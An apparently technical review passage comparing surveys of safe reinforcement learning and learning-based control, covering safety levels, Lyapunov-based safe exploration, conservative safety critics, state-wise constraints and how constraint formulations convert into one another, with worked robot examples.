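| I | Encouraged | $c_k^j\le\epsilon_j$ with a penalty on $\epsilon_j$, or $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k c_k^j\big]\le d_j$ |

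In the first form of Level I, $\epsilon_j$ is how far the policy may exceed the limit, and the penalty discourages it from doing so. The second form is the constraint of a CMDP, apart from the optional discounting, so Brunke and colleagues place the usual CMDP at the lowest level. The office robot that tosses a coin between two routes and breaks an average of 0.1 glasses per run is therefore at Level I, even if it meets its budget exactly.

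Level II sounds much safer than it may be, because the probability applies to each step separately. Suppose a constraint holds with 99 percent probability at every step, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

A robot that chooses ten actions per second takes 100 steps in a ten-second run. If it has a 99 percent chance of satisfying the constraint at each step, and the steps are independent, it violates the constraint at least once in 63 percent of runs. For 99 percent of runs to be free of violations, the probability at each step would need to be about 99.99 percent. If the steps are not independent, a 99 percent probability at each step is consistent with anything from no violation-free runs, when every run has exactly one violation, to 99 percent, when the violations all fall in the same few runs.

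A CMDP can be stricter than this. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.1 for a 100-step run. The probability of having any unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, so at least 90 percent of runs have no unsafe steps. This Level I limit protects people better than the Level II limit above, because the levels rank kinds of requirement, not how strict the numbers in them are.

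Level I also includes both designers who add a penalty without a guarantee that it will prevent accidents and designers who prove that the average number of accidents stays within a limit. The word "encouraged" describes the penalty well but understates what the proof guarantees.

In an appendix, Brunke and colleagues list whether each method satisfies constraints or ensures stability during learning, after learning or both. The levels do not include this timing. They credit none of the risk-averse and uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning methods with satisfying constraints during learning, although several do so afterward.

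### Three families of methods

Brunke and colleagues sort the methods by what each one uses learning for.

| Family | What the designers supply | What data are for | Typical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning uncertain dynamics | A model with errors in it | Correcting the model to improve performance safely | II or III |
| Encouraging safety in reinforcement learning | Usually no model, and sometimes no constraints | Learning the policy, and sometimes the reward or the constraints | I |
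| Certifying learned control | A model and, in many cases, a bound on its errors | Learning a controller, which a separate method then makes safe | II or III |

The methods that learn uncertain dynamics start from three older techniques, including adaptive control and robust control. Adaptive control suits a system whose equations the engineer knows except for a few numbers, such as the weight of a load. The controller adjusts itself while the system runs. In robust control, the engineer fixes a set of possible disturbances in advance and tries to design one controller that keeps the system stable under all of them.

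Model predictive control plans a short way ahead at every step, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the system's new state. Its robust version keeps each plan far enough inside the safety limits that disturbances of a known maximum size can't push the system past them. For example, if a robot must stay within 1 meter of the center of a corridor, and disturbances are known to push it at most 0.3 meters off its planned path, it will stay within the limit as long as every plan stays within 0.7 meters of the center. Engineers call the band around the planned path a tube.

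These techniques are safe but tend to perform poorly, because they prepare for the worst case. If experience shows that the robot never strays more than 0.1 meters from its plan, it can use 0.9 meters of the corridor instead of 0.7. But a bound estimated from data usually holds only with high probability, so using the extra width may lower the guarantee from Level III to Level II.

One learning-based method avoids this by using two models. Each plan must satisfy the tightened constraints under the original model and its fixed error bound, while a neural network predicts which of the acceptable plans will work best. If the network is wrong, the robot performs worse but stays safe, as long as the error bound is correct.

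Other methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction. An adaptive controller tested on four-rotor drones relies less on the learned correction when its error bar is larger. In robust control, engineers can prepare for fewer disturbances as the error bar shrinks, though the methods that Brunke and colleagues review ensure stability without handling limits on states or actions. Predictive control handles these limits, but with a nonlinear model it has to approximate how errors grow over several steps, and the approximation can invalidate the probability guarantee.

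The reinforcement learning family contains much of what the CMDP surveys cover, including the Lagrangian method. It also includes safety critics, which are learned functions that predict whether an action will lead to failure so that the agent can choose another. Safety critics reach only Level I because their predictions are learned from experience and may be wrong. Robust methods in this family deliberately expose the agent to difficulties during training. In one approach, a second agent learns to destabilize the system while the first learns to control it. In another, the designers randomly vary properties such as friction in simulation, and a quadrotor trained this way avoided collisions better in the real world.

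Certification methods take a controller trained without regard to safety and restrict it or correct its actions. Many use a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Others limit how sharply a neural network's output can change with its input, which can be enough to prove stability for some systems.

Some of the boundaries are loose. Brunke and colleagues place SafeOpt, a method that tries new settings only where a Gaussian process predicts they will be safe, in the reinforcement learning family, although they define its safety by the formulas for Levels II and III. They also place the safety layer in that family. They acknowledge that it corrects actions much as the filters in the certification family do, but it learns its constraints instead of deriving them from a model. Two methods that do nearly the same thing to an action can therefore be in different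 families if their designers started with different knowledge.

### Enlarging a safe region from data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that improves a policy while proving that, with high probability, the system can always recover. Brunke and colleagues place the algorithm at Level II, in the family of methods that learn uncertain dynamics.

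The algorithm keeps the system inside its region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy returns the system to a goal state without leaving the set. For a pendulum balanced by a motor, the goal is the upright position, and the region ends at the tilt beyond which the motor is too weak to bring the pendulum back. The region depends on the policy, so changing the policy can also change which states are safe.

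Berkenkamp and colleagues find the region of attraction using a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It works like height in a bowl with the goal at the bottom. If the policy moves the system downhill from every state with $v(x)\le c$, all those states belong to the region. The engineer only has to check single steps rather than follow the system until it settles.

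The difficulty is that nobody knows exactly where a step leads. A Gaussian process predicts the next state as $\mu_n(x,u)$ after $n$ measurements, with an uncertainty $\sigma_n(x,u)$. The algorithm checks a grid of states and accepts one only if

$$v\big(\mu_n(x,u)\big)+L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u)\;<\;v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,\qquad u=\pi(x).$$

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the next height. The constant $L_v$ limits how fast the height can change with distance, and $\beta_n$ sets how wide the error bars are. On the right, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The constant $L_{\Delta v}$ turns this distance into a safety margin that covers the states between the grid points.

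Suppose the present height is 1, the predicted next height is 0.90, the model uncertainty adds 0.08 and the margin for the grid is 0.05. The state fails the test because the next height could be as much as 0.98, which is above the limit of 0.95 (1 minus the margin). If further measurements reduce the uncertainty to 0.03, the state passes because the next height is at most 0.93. The policy and the pendulum have not changed, but the added data make it possible to prove that the state was already safe.

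The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Improve the policy for the current model.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid point with $v(x)\le c$ passes the test.
3. List the states and actions from which even the pessimistic prediction lands inside this region.
4. Try the most uncertain of them, with the current policy as a backup.
5. Add the result to the model.

An exploratory action may move the system uphill as long as it lands inside the region, because the policy can bring it back from there. This lets the agent learn about actions that its policy would never choose.

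Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on four main assumptions. The dynamics and the policy must not change abruptly between neighboring states. The error bars must contain the true dynamics, for all states, actions and amounts of data at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Someone must also supply a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe in some small region. They also treat the dynamics as deterministic, so the only randomness is measurement noise.

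Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that the estimated region always lies inside the true one and that collecting data never takes the system out of it. They also prove that the algorithm eventually explores at least as much as an idealized algorithm with a nearly exact model of each safe action's effect. The exploration guarantee applies to a version that no computer can run in general. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

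Berkenkamp's team tried the algorithm on a simulated pendulum, starting from a prior model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had enlarged the safe region and greatly improved the policy, a small neural network, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the error bars required by the theory were wide enough to make learning slow, so the team fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 instead. They note that the algorithm's test then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. This guarantee is weaker, in the same way that 99 percent safety at each step can mean only 37 percent over the run.

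The grid is another limitation. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum, which has two state variables (angle and speed), needs 10,000 points. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has six state variables and would need a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using a finer grid only where needed.

A pendulum experiment in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows why the error bars matter. The prior model had the wrong mass and friction, and the safe region calculated from it included states from which the pendulum would fall, so a safety proof based on that model would have been wrong. The learning algorithm started with tilts of at most 5 degrees, and its estimate of the safe region stayed conservative.

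### Safety level, data and a shared benchmark

Brunke and colleagues summarize their classification in a figure that plots methods by safety level and by reliance on data. The figure presents a trade-off as central to the field, in which methods that depend mainly on data tend to offer weaker guarantees than those that depend on prior models.

The reviewed papers tested their methods too differently to establish whether the guarantees are useful in practice, and the figure doesn't show this either. Work on uncertain dynamics relied heavily on abstract numerical examples, while reinforcement learning papers mostly used simulations. The certification family had the largest share of experiments on real robots. Fewer than half of all the papers came with public code.

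The Toronto group therefore built a benchmark that both communities could use. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) includes three simulated systems: a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and another that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. The software provides the system's equations and constraints in a form that a control method can use directly, though a reinforcement learning algorithm can ignore them. Experimenters can also make the equations wrong on purpose, or add noise and wind.

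This benchmark applies constraints at each step, whereas Safety Gym allowed every agent a limited number of unsafe steps. It also lets experimenters measure how useful a flawed model is. Gu and colleagues consider it potentially better suited than Safety Gym or the gridworlds to research on moving from simulation to real robots, because it includes many of the imperfections of real robots.

Yuan and colleagues compared a predictive controller that uses a Gaussian process with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Before any training, the controller already did as well as the algorithms did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. The researchers attribute this largely to the controller's reasonable prior model, so the result reflects rough knowledge of how the system works as much as the quality of the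 learning method.

The same experiments also compared how often the methods violated constraints on the cart-pole task. The predictive controller and a certified controller needed far less data than a reinforcement learning agent with a safety layer to reduce violations. After training, however, all three satisfied the constraints about equally well. A Level I method can therefore match Level II and III methods in measured safety, at least on a small simulated problem, but it gives no reason to expect the same result under untested conditions.

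The model-based controllers coped better than the model-free agents when Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole, but not when they added noise to the actions.

Brunke and colleagues ran their own demonstrations of one method from each family. The predictive controller used 80 seconds of data to fly a quadrotor, while the reinforcement learning agents used more than nine hours of data to balance a pole. They say the results are not meant to show that one approach is superior, and the tasks are too different to support that conclusion anyway.

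### What the guarantees rest on

The split between known and unknown components shows a designer's assumptions, which a CMDP does not. Brunke and colleagues argue that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. A Level III guarantee means that no violation can occur if the assumptions hold. The robot in the corridor is guaranteed to stay within its limits only if nothing pushes it more than 0.3 meters off course, and a collision with a cleaning cart might push it half a meter.

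The survey lists checking assumptions as one of the field's open challenges, because it is hard to verify a bound on disturbances or on the smoothness of the dynamics before the robot operates. The levels don't measure how well a method's assumptions have been checked. A Level III method with a doubtful bound therefore ranks above a Level II method with a well-tested model, and a buyer who looked only at the level might choose the more dangerous robot.

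The review also leaves out perception, state estimation, planning and systems with several agents. It assumes that the controller has direct, though possibly noisy, measurements of the state. A robot that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway can satisfy every constraint in its calculations and still collide with it. Brunke and colleagues discuss imperfect measurements as an open challenge and list safety in human-robot interaction and multi-agent learning among the open questions.

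Formally, the problem statement can include a specification problem, because the task cost and the constraints can both have unknown components. Several of the reviewed methods use these components. In one predictive controller for repeated tasks, the robot compares the task cost it predicted with the cost it incurred, then avoids states that turned out worse than expected. The 2016 work on safe exploration with Gaussian processes treats the reward as unknown and requires it to stay above a safety threshold. A later extension treats the task objective and the safety measure as two separate unknown functions. The safety layer is another example, since it learns its constraints.

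In all of these methods, the robot can measure the missing quantity once it acts, because the data include constraint values and step costs. But if the robot breaks the vase that nobody mentioned, it gets no measurement of the damage unless a person labels it as a violation.

### When there is no model

Researchers in reinforcement learning object that designers often have neither a model nor a safe controller to start from. Kushwaha and Biron, who praise the review's safety levels, describe reliance on prior information about the system as a key drawback of shields, which are safety filters built from logical specifications. Even Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly criticize methods that assume a safe backup policy for every situation, since it isn't clear how anyone would find one. Their own method needs a safe policy only near the goal, where a rough model is usually accurate enough to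 design one.

The objection is strongest for systems that are hard to describe. The equations of motion for the planar quadrotor in *safe-control-gym* fit on three lines. A legged robot is harder to describe because its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Brunke and colleagues list such systems among those that existing methods have yet to cover. An office where people walk around and move the furniture has no equations of motion.

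Model-free methods still need prior knowledge. Interior-point methods and methods that use Lyapunov functions to solve CMDPs both need a safe initial policy. Other methods learn what is dangerous from examples of failure, so someone has to decide where those failures can happen. One of the safety critics in the review learns from failures in simulation before moving to a new task. The agent never sees the simulator's equations, but an engineer has to write them. If they leave out how a loaded tray tips, the agent will have to learn that while carrying real glasses.

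## Surveys of state-wise safety and of constraint formulations, 2023 and 2024

Brunke and colleagues had placed the usual limit on average cost at the lowest of their three safety levels. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed the strictest kind of limit in what they call the first review of state-wise safe reinforcement learning. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues compared seven kinds of limit and worked out which ones can replace others.

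### A limit on every step

Most early work on CMDPs used cumulative or chance constraints. Zhao and colleagues object that many critical constraints in real applications are "instantaneous and deterministic". For example, a self-driving car must never hit anyone, and a robot carrying a glass must never drop it in mid-air, no matter how safely they behave the rest of the time.

Their state-wise CMDP keeps the states, actions, rewards and costs of an ordinary CMDP but changes which policies may compete for the highest return. It admits only policies that keep every cost within its limit at each step:

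$$\bar\Pi_C=\{\pi : C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w_i \text{ for every } i \text{ and every step of every run}\}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the limit on cost $C_i$ for a single step. The condition applies to each step separately rather than to a sum or average, so safe steps can't make up for an unsafe one.

Taken literally, this is very demanding. Suppose that on either route, a passer-by would knock a glass out of the office robot's gripper once in a million runs. Then no policy that carries glasses belongs to $\bar\Pi_C$, and the designers must either stop counting such accidents as violations or accept a small probability of them. Zhao and colleagues accept a small probability of violation in practice, since they credit some methods with a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

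### Safety layers and end-to-end learning

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* divides methods mainly by whether they aim for safety during training or after convergence. Some methods that aim for safety during training start from a set of policies that designers already know to be safe and push the agent back whenever it leaves that set. Others start from one safe policy and enlarge the safe set as evidence comes in, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with a pendulum. Zhao and colleagues consider this second approach less dependent on prior knowledge but more cautious in its exploration. Methods that aim for safety after convergence penalize violations but let the agent explore freely.

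The survey also divides methods by structure. In a hierarchical method, one component proposes an action for the task and a separate safety layer checks it and corrects it if necessary. In an end-to-end method, a single policy learns to be both useful and safe. The published version compares 18 methods, grouped here where their entries are similar.

| When, and with what structure | Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | How it judges safety | How it enforces safety |
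|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After convergence, safety layer | Conservative safety critics (CSC) | No | None listed | Learned cost | Samples actions |
| After convergence, safety layer | Unrolling safety layer; Lyapunov-based policy gradient | No | None listed | Learned cost | Adjusts the action |
| After convergence, safety layer | RL-CBF, a barrier-function filter | Yes | Known dynamics and reliable error bars | Learned cost | Adjusts the action |
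| After convergence, end-to-end | Lagrangian; SSAC; AutoCost | No | For SSAC, an energy function defined in advance | Learned estimate of future cost | Trains the policy |
| During training, safety layer | Reachability-based trajectory safeguard | Yes | Known dynamics | Set of reachable states | Samples whole trajectories |
| During training, safety layer | Safety layer of Dalal and colleagues | No | Linear cost functions | Learned cost | Adjusts the action |
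| During training, safety layer | ShieldNN; Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Yes | Known dynamics | Known cost | Adjusts the action |
| During training, safety layer | Implicit safe set algorithm | Yes | An accurate simulator | Simulates the next step | Samples actions |
| During training, safety layer | Recovery RL | No | None listed | Learned cost | Trains a policy |
| During training, safety layer | MIND; UAISSA | Yes | An exact learned model; smooth dynamics | Learned cost | Adjusts the action |
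| During training, end-to-end | Berkenkamp and colleagues | Yes | Smooth dynamics and a safe initial policy | Known cost | Trains the policy |
| During training, end-to-end | SafeExpOpt-MDP; SNO-MDP | Yes | Dynamics that the agent can query | Learned cost | Samples actions |

Nine of the eleven methods for safety during training have a guarantee, compared with one of the seven for safety after convergence. Each of the ten guarantees depends on a listed assumption.

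The last column separates two ways of correcting an action. Some layers sample new actions until one passes the safety check, which can be slow and can hurt performance on the task. Others adjust the proposed action $a_{\text{old}}$ to the closest safe one by solving $\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-a_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ subject to the safety check. If a robot proposes 1.5 meters per second and any speed up to 1 is safe, adjustment sets the speed to 1, while sampling could pick any safe speed.

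SafeExpOpt-MDP shows how an end-to-end agent can learn an unknown cost without causing harm. The agent enters a state only if that state is safe even under the largest plausible prediction error, is one step from a state already known to be safe, and allows the agent to get back. SNO-MDP first expands the safe region with similar caution, then looks for reward inside it. This order makes it possible to prove that the final policy is nearly optimal.

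End-to-end training for state-wise limits turned out to be hard. The Lagrangian method penalizes violations with one multiplier, but a state-wise problem has a separate constraint for every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A neural network can give each state its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, as in SSAC. But multipliers already lag behind the policy, and a network spreads each error to neighboring states. It can also stop assigning a high multiplier to a dangerous state once the agent no longer visits it.

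Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and affects the policy immediately. They also train the multiplier network towards the target $\max(\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),0)$, where $\rho$ is the penalty's strength and $F(s)$ is above 0 if the policy will violate the constraint from $s$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=2$, the target is 2 for a state with $F=0.5$ and 0 for one with $F=-1$. They believe their method is the first to stabilize such networks, which suggests that the empty "guarantee" entries for end-to-end methods in 2023 described the field fairly.

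### Conservative safety critics

A legged robot that falls while learning to run may be too damaged to try again. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces CSC, a method designed to limit such failures during learning without a model, a safe backup controller or a map of unsafe states. The agent needs only a cost signal that is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the run, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. CSC constrains this probability to be at most $\chi$.

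The safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$ is a neural network that estimates how likely the run is to end in failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Early in training the agent has seen few failures, and an ordinary critic might be too optimistic about actions it knows little about. CSC therefore trains the critic to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

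where $D$ is the agent's stored experience, $y$ is the estimate that this experience supports and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. The squared term fits the critic to experience. The bracket raises the estimate for actions that the current policy favors and lowers it for actions in the stored data. An action that the policy favors but the agent has rarely tried therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone would suggest.

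When the agent acts, it draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if

$$Q_C(s,a)\le\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat F),$$

where $\hat F$ is the share of recent runs that failed. The agent draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate rises above 0.03, the threshold becomes negative, so no estimated probability can pass and the agent always takes whichever action looks least dangerous.

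The policy update combines a Lagrange multiplier with CPO's restriction on how far the policy can move. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi+B+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B$ is the overshoot that CPO's bound already allows, $\zeta$ covers the error in measuring the failure rate from a limited number of runs, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, $B$ is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. Without $\Delta$, the bound exceeds 1 once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.0007, and it is then uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. An overestimate of 0.01 would lower the bound by 1, so the proof, like the algorithm, relies heavily on the critic overestimating danger.

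Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. CSC reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and did about as well or better on the tasks. It still failed quite often at first, even with $\chi=0$, because the critic is inaccurate early on and the agent has to experience failures to learn what they are. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 runs. The experiments used four random seeds per setting, and in the walking task the methods started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

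Zhao and colleagues describe CSC as a proposal for safe exploration during training, yet they file it under safety after convergence. They object that an imperfect critic weakens the guarantee. That is a good reason to deny CSC a state-wise guarantee during training, but they don't give it one after convergence either. The survey divides state-wise methods by timing, which leaves no category for a chance constraint that applies during training, as CSC's does. CSC limits the probability of failure at every update, and with a limit of 0.03, about one run in 33 may fail.

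### What a guarantee costs

Zhao and colleagues identify two trade-offs in their comparison. One is between guarantees and scalability. A method that uses exact equations of motion can firmly guarantee safety, but only for systems whose equations are known. ShieldNN, for example, works for vehicles that follow a simplified bicycle model. The data MIND needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and its guarantee assumes that the learned model is exact. Methods that assume less apply to more systems but lose the guarantee, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that one can easily be derived for a snake robot or a humanoid.

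The other trade-off is whether an agent must be safe throughout training or only after it converges. An agent that may visit unsafe states while learning sees more of its environment and can end up with a higher return. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety after convergence suits agents that can do little harm at first and become more dangerous as they become more capable. This fits a robot that barely moves at first, but the more familiar case is a beginner that makes harmful mistakes early, such as dropping the objects it picks up. They give a better reason in their conclusion, where they recommend requiring safety only after convergence when people can contain the early risk, as they can in a simulator.

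They end with three open problems. The first is the need for prior knowledge. Exact equations are rarely available, querying a real system can be expensive or risky, and even the assumption of smooth dynamics is hard to verify. They consider learned models the most promising solution, provided that the system can detect and correct errors in its model. The second is achieving high return. A safety layer distorts the reward signal, because the agent proposes one action and receives the reward for another, while end-to-end methods can collect reward only inside a safe region that grows slowly. The third is that end-to-end methods lack guarantees after convergence. They suggest extending CPO's bound on total cost to single steps. Wachi and colleagues list state-wise constrained policy optimization, an algorithm from Zhao's group the same year, as having a guarantee after convergence, but they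 place it under limits on the average cost of each step.

### Harm that adds up

A year before Zhao's survey, Gu and colleagues noted that for some applications, such as robot-motion planning and resource allocation, it is natural to measure the cost of a whole run instead of a single state or action. Resource allocation is a convincing example, since a delivery robot with a limited battery has to limit the total energy it uses, and no single step uses too much. Motion planning is a mixed case, because energy and wear add up over a path but a collision does not become acceptable if the rest of the path is clear.

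Both claims are right, but about different quantities. A limit on the total suits harms that good behavior elsewhere can offset, and a limit on each step suits the rest. Zhao and colleagues show that harms that can't be offset are common and serious, but a survey restricted to limits on each step can't show that they make up most of what designers need to limit.

Zhao and colleagues also pair "state-wise" with "hard", but recent applications separate them. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) reserves hard constraints for physical failure, such as excessive load on the aircraft. Six soft constraints are meant to keep altitude, speed and flight-path angle within normal operating ranges. These are state-wise because they concern the aircraft's present condition, but an agent may break them without ending the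 run.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes a scheme in which the probability of ending a run depends on the worst constraint violation at that moment. An impact therefore counts in full when it happens, whatever the robot does in the rest of the run. The probability can reach 1 for a hard constraint but stays lower for a soft one, which gives the robot a chance to recover and learn from the violation.

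Some limits on a total become limits on a single step if designers add a variable to the state. For example, "use at most one full battery per run" is a limit on the total. If the state includes the battery's charge, the same rule becomes "never let the charge fall below zero", which the robot can check at every step.

### Seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues use this idea to relate constraints that look different. They argue that choosing a constraint comes before choosing an algorithm, and they list seven common formulations. In the table, $c_h \in [0, 1]$ is the cost at step $h$, $\xi$ is the limit, and "always" means with probability 1.

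| Formulation | Constraint | Example for an office robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_h\gamma^h c_h\big]\le\xi$ | Break at most 0.1 glasses per run on average |
| 2. Expected visits to unsafe states | As in 1, with $c_h=1$ in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere | Spend at most two steps per run in the loading bay on average |
| 3. Joint chance constraint | $\Pr(\text{any unsafe state during the run})\le\xi$ | Enter the loading bay in at most 1 run in 100 |
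| 4. Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_h]\le\xi_h$ for every $h$ | Keep average breakage low at every step |
| 5. Total cost, always | $\Pr\big(\sum_h\gamma^h c_h\le\xi\big)=1$ | Never break more than one glass in a run |
| 6. Cost at each step, always | $\Pr(c_h\le\xi)=1$ for every $h$ | Never exceed a fixed speed |
| 7. As in 6, with a changing limit | $\Pr(c_h\le\xi_h)=1$ for every $h$ | Never exceed a speed limit that changes during the run |

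Zhao's state-wise CMDP corresponds to the sixth formulation. The list also reflects Liu and colleagues' earlier distinction between cumulative and instantaneous constraints, but Wachi and colleagues emphasize the difference between the four formulations that average over runs or limit a probability and the three that must hold in every run. Their discussion groups the joint chance constraint with the averages. They expect the stricter group to be generally safer but yield less reward.

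But depending on the limits chosen, a rule that must always hold can be more permissive than a limit on the average. The robot breaks one glass in a fifth of its runs through the corridor. It can use the corridor every time if no run may ever break more than one glass, but only half the time under the average limit of 0.1.

### Exact and conservative conversions

One formulation converts exactly into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind allows the same policies. In a conservative conversion, the new constraint allows only some of those policies. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint, but it may exclude the best policy.

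| From | To | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Expected visits to unsafe states | 1. Expected total cost | Exact |
| 1. Expected total cost | 4. Expected cost at each step | Exact, with limits that depend on the policy |
| 5. Total cost, always | 7. Changing limit at each step, always | Exact, with limits that depend on cost already incurred |
| 6. Fixed limit at each step, always | 7. Changing limit at each step, always | Exact |
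| 3. Joint chance constraint | 2. Expected visits to unsafe states, without discounting | Conservative |

The second and third rows depend on the remaining budget $\eta_h$, which works like the charge in a battery:

$$\eta_0=\xi,\qquad \eta_{h+1}=\frac{\eta_h-c_h}{\gamma}.$$

Since costs can't be negative, the total stays within $\xi$ exactly when each cost stays within the remaining budget, $c_h\le\eta_h$. For example, if the budget is 2 and there is no discounting, costs of 1, 0 and 1 leave 1, 1 and 0 after each step. Any later positive cost exceeds the limit.

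These conversions are exact only if the limit at each step can depend on the cost already incurred. For example, suppose a run has two steps and a total cost budget of 1. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at only one of the steps is within the budget, whichever step it is. Any fixed limits that allow both of these policies must permit a cost of 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy that incurs a total cost of 2, which is twice the budget.

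When the limit on a total must always hold, the remedy is practical because the agent can track its remaining budget as part of the state. When the limit is on an expected total, the step limits are averages of the remaining budget over all the runs that the policy might produce. They change whenever the policy changes, and the agent can't read them from the run it is in. Wachi and colleagues recommend the fourth and seventh formulations as promising targets for new algorithms because limits on single steps are easier to handle, but their proofs support this better for the seventh.

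### Average violations and the chance of any violation

The conservative conversion in the last row is the most useful one for designers, because joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly. It can be worked out with costs of 0 or 1. Let $N$ be the number of violations in a run. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[N\ge1]$ is 1 if the run has any violation and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds $N$. Taking averages gives

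$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

If the expected total cost is at most 0.01, at most 1 percent of runs contain any violation, even if violations cluster or one makes the next more likely.

The converse fails. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 are clean and the remaining one contains 50 violations. The chance of any violation is 1 percent, but the expected cost is

$$0.01\times 50=0.5,$$

which is fifty times the limit. An algorithm that enforces an expected cost of 0.01 would reject this policy, although it satisfies the chance constraint exactly. If the designers care only whether a run is clean, they have lost an acceptable policy and perhaps a good deal of return. If they also care how many glasses break, the rejection is right and the chance constraint was too weak. The two quantities coincide when a run ends at its first violation, as in CSC.

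The guarantee in the first direction also needs both of its conditions, because it can fail if costs are discounted or made smaller. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts as only about 0.007, so a policy that commits one in every run would satisfy a limit of 0.01 on expected discounted cost. Similarly, if breaking a glass costs 0.01 instead of 1, the robot can break one in every run and stay within the limit.

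A limit of zero avoids most of these differences. If costs can't be negative and the discount factor is above zero, an expected total cost of zero means that violations have probability zero at every step. The seven formulations then allow the same policies, provided they use the same unsafe states and set all limits to zero. Gu and colleagues had warned that a zero limit can ruin performance, and researchers are still developing algorithms for this case. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the return. For finite problems, Wagner and colleagues show that an idealized version still reaches zero cost and the highest return possible at that cost.

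### Conflicting entries for the same methods

Wachi and colleagues also record when each method guarantees safety. Of the 47 entries in their comparison, 23 concern expected total cost. Eighteen of those 23 learn by interacting with an environment, and only one of the 18 guarantees safety during training, compared with seven of the eight entries under the sixth formulation. The form of a constraint is a separate question from when a method guarantees safety, but the two tend to be related in published methods.

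Zhao's survey and Wachi's disagree about several of the methods they share.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CSC | After convergence, no guarantee | Expected total cost, no guarantee |
| Safety layer of Dalal and colleagues | During training, no guarantee | Each step, always; guaranteed during and after training |
| RL-CBF | After convergence, guaranteed | Each step, always; guaranteed during and after training |
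| Recovery RL | During training, no guarantee | Visits to unsafe states, no guarantee |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | During training, guaranteed | Each step, always; guaranteed during and after training |

The two surveys disagree most clearly about the safety layer. Bharadhwaj and colleagues differ from both surveys, citing it among methods that become safe only once training has converged. The disagreement is partly about assumptions. Zhao and colleagues discount the layer's guarantee because it requires costs to be linear in the action, a condition most real systems don't meet. But they accept MIND's guarantee, which requires a perfect model. Wachi's table lists Berkenkamp's method under a formulation that requires safety "always", although the method's guarantee holds only with high probability. Both surveys are reliable on what a method aims to do, but readers need the original paper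 to learn what it proves.

Wachi and colleagues define safety during training by the harm an agent can do while learning. They count offline methods as safe during training because the agent learns from recorded data and never acts. Three of the methods they list are safe during training but have no guarantee afterwards. This is impossible under Zhao's definition, which requires every policy the algorithm passes through during training to be safe, including the last.

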